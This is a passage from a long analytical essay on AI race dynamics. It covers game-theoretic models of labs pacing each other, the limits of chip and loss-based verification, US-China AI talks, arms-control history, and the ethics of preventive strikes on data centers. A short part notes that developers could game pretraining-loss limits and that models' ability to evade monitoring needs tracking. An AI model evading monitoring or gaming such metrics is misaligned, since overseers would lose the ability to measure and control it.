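A hazard in the lowest range for firms may still be high for everyone else. At 2% a month, the chance of disaster within a year is 21%, and the firms would accept it because they stand to lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. Otherwise, someone else has to make them slow down.

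Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, partly because firms don't have to slow down as much to stay in step with it. If safety research moved at three quarters of the firms' maximum speed, the two limits would fall to 1.25% and 2.5%.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead waits while its rival races to catch up, and then the two move together. In one worked example, a leader that slows down ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, even if its rival never slows down. But if AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing. An agreement may therefore become harder to reach the longer the race has run.

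Washington would also find this bargain hard to accept. The leading country can support an equal slowdown because it would stay ahead, but in this equilibrium the United States would have to let China catch up.

### Models that rivals can't see

The threat of a race deters cheating less if the cheating can stay secret. To find out how much less, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it. A firm that cheats keeps the lead it builds during that delay, even if its rival then races at full speed.

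The table applies their formula to the example above, assuming that firms discount later profits by 7.5% a month:

| Monthly hazard beyond the threshold | Longest secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | None, because firms race anyway |
| 2.75% | 2 months |
| 3% | 4 months |
| 3.75% | 12.5 months |
| Above 5% | Any length |

In this version, two firms that start level may still race at every level of danger, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint had much less effect than a rule that applied to all labs.

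AI companies already keep models to themselves for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts that Anthropic published in December, which include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Publishing the charts reduced the secrecy somewhat, and evaluators inside the company could reduce it further.

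In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information helps firms deter cheating because they can respond to each other. Teams in Armstrong's model often took more risks when they knew their rivals' capabilities, but they made a single choice and could not respond to each other afterwards. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if it comes with an agreement on how each side will respond.

### Why better monitoring can backfire

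*Racing to Ruin* lets each firm choose only between developing at full speed and stopping permanently. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they can stop without a treaty. Eventually the risk outweighs the extra profit from being ahead, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first.

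If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. If they are slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although both could also stop. In the paper's main example, the delay would have to be very long. If its unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year, and the firms can get stuck racing only if they take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

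That calculation assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. A real developer might behave like this if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary. A rational firm's choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be rational too:

| Average time to notice a stop | Always race if trust is below | Race forever or stop together if trust is between | Stopping first can pay if trust is above |
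|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 7% and 30% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 9% and 17% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 11% and 13% | 13% |
| 6 months | 8% | No such range | 8% |

With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first, so they may also race forever. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to hold out, so two rational firms will probably both stop. In the same example, if detection takes two years and each firm is 80% sure that the other is rational, the paper's formulas give at most a 0.3% chance that two rational firms race forever.

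For a firm that is only 10% sure, better monitoring first breaks the agreement and then restores it. If detection takes two years, the firm can stop together with a rational rival. If detection takes 15 months, the firm always races, and if it takes six months, the two can again stop together.

An agreement to slow down can fail if each firm waits for proof that its rival has stopped. If that proof takes two years to arrive, waiting for it exposes a firm to two more years of danger, so the firm stops on the agreed date. If proof arrives sooner, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If detection is faster still, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow before the first firm has lost much, so one of them is willing to start.

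The required trust is low here only because racing is so dangerous. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45% instead of 63%, a firm facing a two-year delay would need to be at least 38% sure of its rival. If the danger were more moderate, doubts about the rival's judgment could easily prevent an agreement.

Real developers can also restart their projects. Fudenberg and Koh think the threat of resuming might help firms stop earlier, but they have not yet worked out that case. They also consider a danger that continues after everyone has stopped. Firms that already face a severe risk of this kind may race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. People might therefore hold back before they build a very dangerous technology but not afterwards.

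### Two states and a 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could suit two rival states. In their model, each state chooses once whether to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

Their formulas compare the loss from a catastrophe with the gain from winning safely. If the loser gets nothing and capability largely decides the winner, the results are:

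| Who is competing | Both race if the loss is | Result in between | Both pause if the loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two level rivals | Less than 1.6 times the gain | Both race or both pause | More than 8.9 times the gain |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning, and a laggard | Less than 1.4 times | Leader pauses, laggard races | More than 3.6 times |

A government that thinks losing control could mean extinction should probably judge the loss to be far more than nine times the gain. It would then pause even if its rival raced. Evenly matched rivals who see the danger as serious but less extreme have to trust each other, and a country that is behind may be tempted to exploit a cautious leader.

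Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% and defend it with surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those surveys covered the danger from advanced AI in general, while the 15% represents only the extra danger from racing. If that extra danger were 5%, level rivals would both race unless a catastrophe was at least 2.9 times as bad as winning was good. Smaller precautions would also slow a state less in the model, so it would pause alone once that ratio passed 5.2 rather than 8.9.

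Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize how harmful losing control of AI would be. They point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the same year. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which suggests the trend can reverse. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of ban the model supports.

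The model has no secret cheating, because a state that chooses to pause really does pause. Real governments would need to check.

### Counting chips and measuring models

Chips and data centers are the easiest things to inspect. A few factories make the best chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with what they find in each data center. It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since the same ones can serve customers or train a new model. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how it divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. It wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures.

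An agreement could limit the computing power used to train any one model. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit set at that threshold would not have covered them.

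In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Two models trained with the same computing power can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a developer with better methods can stay under a limit on computing power and still build more capable models.

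That also makes hidden chips more useful. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 8,000 chips could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. The AI Futures Project's Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. If there were 10 million H100s in the world, the 1.5% they missed would be 150,000 chips, enough to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three weeks.

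*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, raised this worry about Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every large cluster. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's figure covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more. Developers also run many experiments to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap on each country's total chips could therefore slow research even though a cap on individual training runs would miss capable models.

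Another approach is to measure the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text.

Kaplan welcomes the idea but thinks loss is inadequate by itself, because it doesn't capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker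 model first.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Companies could also cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and still be dangerous. They support loss limits as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan also wants to track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

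### What evaluators see and what they can tell

Most of those measurements require someone inside the company. In *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 (2026)*, outside evaluators with a high level of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

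That fear is reasonable, because a full report on a better training method would help rivals adopt it. But keeping the evidence secret makes an evaluator less useful to an agreement, because a rival lab can't check the evidence and has to trust METR's conclusion. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. American companies might still trust an organization that works with all of them. China has less reason to trust an American evaluator, and the United States would be reluctant to let a Chinese one see its best algorithms.

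The evaluators could instead answer only yes or no to a few narrow questions that both sides had agreed on, such as whether any unreleased model had passed a certain test. But they would still have to know that the company had shown them every model. A state could move a few hundred researchers and a copy of a model to a secret site, and evaluators would probably find the state's chips more easily than its ideas.

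### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have barely begun to discuss such checks. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled further talks for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts saw value in regular working groups that could stop problems from escalating.

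ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical and don't limit what anyone may build. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue". The American name sounds more ambitious, but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel could also reduce the false alarms that make threats of sabotage dangerous. But it only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

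The Soviet Union and the United States set up their own hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. So a hotline can come shortly before a real agreement, though in that case the leaders on both sides already wanted an agreement.

Trump has refused to go further with China on AI safety. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says it must develop under human control. Other Chinese statements about the danger have been mixed, and Xi's remark doesn't commit China to slowing down.

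Like any developer that is behind, China has reason to refuse an equal slowdown. It might ask for more chips in return for restraint, but American officials would see supplying them as giving up the lead. The two governments may find it easier to agree on preventing things that neither wants, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required neither side to give up anything it wanted.

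### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without them

Some rivals have kept their arms control promises and others have not. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and could check any vehicle leaving it that was big enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

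The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The agreement had held while inspectors were in place, although relations between the two countries were also much better then.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the program until 1992.

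Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the United States was cheating too, although it had given up its biological weapons in 1969. This resembles the low-trust case in *Racing to Ruin*, in which a side that expects no restraint from its rival shows none itself. Inspections could have corrected the Soviet mistake and exposed the Soviet program.

A treaty on large AI data centers has a better chance of holding than one on AI methods, because violations would be easier to detect. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centers, as they counted missiles, which are large, come from a few factories and have no civilian use. They would struggle to find a new algorithm or to tell forbidden research from permitted research. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because a laboratory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines.

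Inspectors would have less time to catch cheating on AI than they had with germ weapons or nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union hid its germ program for about two decades without gaining power over the United States, which still had its nuclear weapons. A government that expects superintelligence to give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage could not tolerate even a few months of undetected cheating. It would therefore want inspectors living beside the data centers, as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk.

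Inspectors would have to look for smaller sites every year. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model each year, a model that needs 8,000 chips today would need only 1,000 after three years. A treaty that limited chips but not algorithms would therefore become steadily easier to break.

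## Can coercion or violence be justified to win or end the race?

Inspectors can catch a country cheating, but somebody then has to decide how to respond. If a government fears its rival's AI, it could offer a better deal, live with the danger, or use force. Wanting to be first is a poor reason for force, because the race endangers people who have no part in it, and rivals have rights too.

### The people who bear the risk

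An AI company's staff and investors accept some danger in return for a share of the gains, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill have made no such bargain. Societies let people endanger strangers a little, as every driver does, but drivers run the same risk from one another, and the law limits how dangerously they may drive. A company that took a 10% chance of killing everyone would be doing something very different, because nobody could avoid the risk.

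Most Americans don't want AI developers to hurry. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said in February that it was moving too fast, and only 2% said too slowly. Support for slowing it down depends on the options people are given. Common Dreams reports a poll in which more than two thirds of voters backed a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until there are guardrails and to ban superintelligence. But in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, people preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% wanted strict regulation even when the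 alternative was minimal regulation "to promote innovation", while 25% did not.

These answers are good evidence that developers don't have the public's permission to race. They are weaker evidence of what the public thinks about a slowdown that would let China catch up, and no evidence of what it thinks about bombing anyone. Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk, and they can't consent for the rest.

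A rival country's citizens have the same claim to safety as one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the view that racing serves a country's interests from the view that racing is morally right, which requires that the country's victory be much better for the world. Only the moral view could justify doing serious harm to foreigners, and every government is inclined to believe that its own victory would be much better for the world.

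### What delay costs

Slowing AI development could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone, people can expect 1,400(1 − *x*) years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

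The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't by itself justify racing. Racers and their critics mostly disagree about whether to launch now or a few years later. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of the population dies in each year of delay. If the risk today is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile as long as it brings the risk down to about 18%. The model overstates the deaths during a short delay, because 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a cut from 20% to 19.5% would be enough. Gan assumes that a year's pause could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, which would make the pause clearly worthwhile at either death rate.

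When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, he usually finds that the best delay is a few years or less. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he thinks it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." A close race would leave little time for that pause.

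Old, sick and poor people have more to gain and less to lose from developing AI quickly, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move somewhat faster. This complicates the case for slowing AI down on behalf of humanity.

All of this counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom has said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. His paper is still a useful corrective, because a slowdown that made AI no safer would only cause more deaths.

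### Force before an attack

A state uses pre-emptive force to counter an attack that is about to happen. It uses preventive force to counter a danger that may come later, because it thinks war is inevitable and would rather fight now. Blitz warns in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that a preventive war easily confirms the belief that war is inevitable, because a country under attack will probably fight back.

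The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether self-defense ever allows a country to strike first. Those who think it does often rely on the case of the *Caroline*, an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such an act requires a danger that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means or moment for deliberation".

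Michael Walzer thought this was too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967, after Egypt massed troops near its border and closed a strait to Israeli ships. But he rejected wars to stop a rival from growing stronger, because gaining power doesn't wrong anyone.

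In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban argued that if every state had a general right to preventive war, wars would become far more common, since two hostile countries could each claim the right against the other, and each would then have good reason to fear an attack. He made a narrow exception for the likely victims of a "rogue state", meaning a state that has a militaristic ideology and a violent record and is building up the means to attack.

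Governments often describe preventive wars as pre-emptive. The American National Security Strategy of 2002, which Blitz quotes, claimed a right to take "preemptive" action even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. The United States invaded Iraq the following year and never found the weapons stockpiles that had been its main reason for invading.

### Striking on a 30% belief

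Suppose a government believes there is a 30% chance that a rival's data center is about to produce superintelligence. The rival has nuclear weapons but hasn't threatened anyone. Would the government be justified in bombing the data center?

It would be hard to show just cause for a strike on a rival. The rival may be preparing something dangerous, and waiting may make it worse, but there is no sign that the rival intends to injure anyone. A defender of the strike could reply that an AI outside anyone's control would kill people whatever its makers intended. This is a fair objection to Walzer's conditions, which he wrote with armies in mind. But it treats the rival as reckless rather than aggressive, and the case for bombing a reckless rival depends heavily on how likely an accident is.

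Force must also be the last resort. The government could first warn the rival, ask to inspect the site, offer to accept inspections itself, or cut off the supply of chips. If superintelligence is only weeks away, there may be no time for these steps, but the government would be skipping them because of a prediction it considers 70% likely to be false.

To judge likely success and proportionality, the government has to make more guesses. Say that a rival with superintelligence has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, that bombing the data center has a 25% chance of preventing this rather than postponing it, and that it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would be just as bad. The strike then averts a 3% chance of catastrophe (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25) and adds a 5% chance of war, so it makes the world more dangerous. Changing one guess at a time gives:

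| Change | Chance of catastrophe averted | Chance of war added | Is the world safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | No |
| The government is 60% sure | 6% | 5% | Slightly |
| Superintelligence always ends in catastrophe | 7.5% | 5% | Yes |
| The strike is 75% likely to work | 9% | 5% | Yes |
| The rival has no nuclear weapons | 3% | 1% | Yes |
| The attacker then builds superintelligence itself, at half the risk | 1.5% | 5% | No |

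How much worse the catastrophe would be than war affects the result most, and the table leaves it out. If the catastrophe is human extinction, and we count that as ten times as bad as a nuclear war with survivors, the strike breaks even when the government is only 5% sure. The 30% is therefore a weak guide to whether a strike is justified. The answer also depends on whether bombing would work and how the rival would respond, and nobody can measure any of these beforehand.

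Bombing may well fail to prevent the catastrophe. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq started a larger and more secret weapons program. A developer with a copy of its model elsewhere could do the same. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real, so the world might not learn whether the government had been right.

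The calculation also leaves out the people inside the building. They have attacked nobody, and there is a 70% chance that they would die because of a danger that did not exist.

### The proposal to use the American nuclear monopoly

In the late 1940s, some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before the Soviet Union got the bomb. They argued that war between two nuclear powers was bound to come and would be far worse than one fought sooner. They included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, even though he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Hendrycks and colleagues write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Russell "proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union", but they leave out an important condition.

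Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, went through Russell's statements, which changed over time:

| Date | Russell's position |
|---|---|
| September 1945, private letter | Only an American war on Russia could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it |
| October 1945, article | Russia should join a world confederation. If it refused after time to reflect, war would be justified |
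| December 1947, speech | A Western alliance should tell Russia to join or face war. He thought it would probably give in |
| March 1948, article | The West should make the threat. He had "no opinion" on whether it would work |
| May 1948, private letter | The West should make the threat, though he did not expect Russia to yield without war |
| November 1948, talk at Westminster School | If Soviet aggression continued, war before Russia had the bomb would be better than war afterwards or surrender |

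Russell therefore wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons. Perkins calls this a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz denies that Russell was advocating war, and compares him to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession. Perkins later replied that he didn't much mind what people called the policy, as long as they understood it.

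The condition matters morally because it gave the Soviet Union a way to avoid the war. But Russell meant the threat. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He never publicly called for an unconditional attack, but he was willing to start a nuclear war if the Soviet Union refused, and in May 1948 he expected it to refuse.

Russell's later accounts are unreliable. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", but in the 1959 interview he said it was "entirely true" and he did not repent of it. He also explained his position as a response to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But Lackey (1984), in *Russell's Contribution to the Study of Nuclear Weapons Policy*, points out that the October 1945 article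 came about ten months before that rejection.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, seems to have gone further. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, reports that he favored preventive war and said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Unlike Russell's threat, this gave the Soviet Union no way to avoid war. But the remark is secondhand and appeared in print only after von Neumann's death, and the American nuclear monopoly had already ended by 1950. Bunk suggests he may have said it for effect, since he enjoyed provoking people. His general support for preventive war is better established than this remark.

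*What Are We Waiting For* describes a public speech in August 1950 in which Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, made a similar argument. He said Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. NSC-68, its main statement of Cold War strategy that year, had already rejected a surprise attack, warning that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive", that allies would doubt its justice, and that victory would do little to settle the conflict of ideas.

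### What happened instead

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and collapsed in 1991, and there was no nuclear war in between. Russell's choice between a small war now, a terrible war later and surrender had left out coexistence. Perkins points out that Russell himself had described something like coexistence in October 1945, as a second-best plan in which the United States would protect allies that agreed not to build bombs.

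This outcome is strong evidence against the claim that war was nearly certain, but only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the two countries would have had about a 1% chance of avoiding one for those 42 years. If it had been 1% a year, they would have had about a 66% chance, so we can't tell from the outcome how much luck was involved.

Russell was also wrong to think that the West would quickly win the war he was threatening. Even in 1949, American officers doubted that they had enough bombs to do so. An ultimatum might also have left the Soviet government unable to back down without humiliation, even if backing down made sense. The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Blitz cites, warned that threats could have this effect and recommended patient containment. An ultimatum to shut down China's leading AI projects would have the same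 problem.

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it considered crippling China's nuclear program. It decided not to, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have also avoided a nuclear war.

People who fear losing control of AI can answer that coexistence worked because each side could deter the other, whereas nobody knows how to deter a superintelligence. That difference is real, but in the 1940s some of the cleverest people in the world thought nuclear war was inevitable, and they were just as sure that their situation was unprecedented.

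### Whether enormous stakes change the answer

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so large enough stakes can lead them to accept a lot of coercion. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average, even if we ignore future generations. Wrecking an empty data center looks minor by comparison, and anyone who rejects force whatever the stakes has to explain why destroying a building would be worse than letting everyone die. Governments already coerce people who have done nothing wrong when they quarantine them to stop an epidemic.

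One answer is that people are bad at judging when they are in such a situation, especially when the conclusion suits them. In the data center example, a government that already wanted to stop its rival could justify the strike by adjusting any of several guesses. The same reasoning could also justify force against people who slow down superintelligence. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die during a year's delay, and someone who was sure that superintelligence would prevent those deaths could claim the right to attack the people causing the delay. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, but two sides with opposite beliefs and equally enormous stakes would both feel entitled to attack.

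The danger grows with the number of parties able to act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If any one of several well-meaning parties can take a step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's benefits will probably take it. Suppose a strike would do more harm than good, and five governments each have an independent 16% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one attacks is 58%. If they acted only when a majority agreed, the chance of an attack would be 3%.

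Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem. If the strike would do more good than harm, and each of the five governments had an 84% chance of recognizing this, all five would agree only 42% of the time. The Security Council, where China and the United States both have vetoes, is prone to this kind of paralysis. The curse is therefore a reason to seek other people's judgment before acting, but not to give every state a veto. Governments that share the same faulty intelligence would also make the same mistake, so requiring a majority would protect them less than these figures suggest.

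Every strike would also set a precedent. If a 30% belief that a rival is close to superintelligence justifies bombing, China could use that rule against the United States, which is closer by most estimates. Ten such strikes, each with a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, would together have a 40% chance of starting at least one. About seven of the ten would hit projects that were nowhere near superintelligence.

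Some philosophers make a different objection, that people have rights which good results don't override. On this view, an engineer who works in a data center has not given up her right to life, and others may not kill her merely because doing so would produce better results overall. Few defend this without exception. Walzer, for example, allowed for a "supreme emergency", in which a community may violate the rights of innocent people because the danger is both imminent and horrifying. He thought Britain faced such an emergency when it fought Nazi Germany nearly alone, but that this no longer excused bombing German cities once Britain had other ways to win. Human extinction would certainly be horrifying enough, but believing there is a 30% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence does not make extinction imminent.

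### Enforcing the law and private violence

Most coercion in the AI race is much milder than bombing. Refusing to sell chips to a rival country may be unfriendly, but it violates nobody's right to life, and states are generally free to choose what they export. A government that closes a domestic lab for breaking safety rules uses force only as a last resort, under a law that voters can change and courts can review. If the rules are reasonable, the government can justify closing the lab as it would justify closing an unsafe factory, without appealing to an emergency.

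An international agreement can bring some of the same protections. Suppose the belief starts at 30% again, but the rival has signed a treaty allowing inspections and then refuses one. If a country hiding a dangerous project would refuse 80% of the time, and an innocent one 10% of the time, the refusal raises the belief to 77%. With the other guesses unchanged, a strike would now avert a 7.7% chance of catastrophe and narrowly pass the test it failed before. Without a treaty, the refusal would be much weaker evidence, because any country might want to keep foreigners out of its best laboratory. The rival would also have agreed to the rules and known the penalty, and the treaty could provide for milder penalties first.

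These protections don't extend to a country that never signed. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centers would cover such countries too. He presents this as enforcement of a worldwide ban, which states would announce in advance and apply to everyone. But a treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. Unless the Security Council authorized the attack, it would be preventive war against a state that had broken no promise. The treaty would not justify that, though the argument from supreme emergency may if Yudkowsky is right that any superintelligence would kill everyone.

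Even lawful enforcement has dangers. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could do harm includes creating a control apparatus strong enough to push the world toward totalitarianism, and causing conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. Monitoring only large data centers would be much less intrusive than monitoring every computer, so the case for enforcement weakens as the number of chips needed to build dangerous AI falls.

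Violence by private people is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky, who is willing to see states use force, has rejected it, partly because an attack on one company would leave the others working. Critch's objection to AI labs attacking their competitors applies at least as strongly to individuals. Bostrom lists radicalization and violence among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire, because they would polarize opinion until institutions could no longer make careful policy.

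An individual attacker has no authority, acts on evidence that nobody else has checked, and has almost no chance of success, since the developer can restore its models from copies and hire new staff. The unilateralist's curse, the risk that someone will act on a mistaken judgment when many people can act alone, is also greatest here, because thousands of people could attack a researcher while only a few governments could bomb a data center. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that they should attack, at least one almost certainly would. People who think their employer is endangering the world can refuse to do the work, or tell the public and the authorities what they know and let others judge whether they are right.
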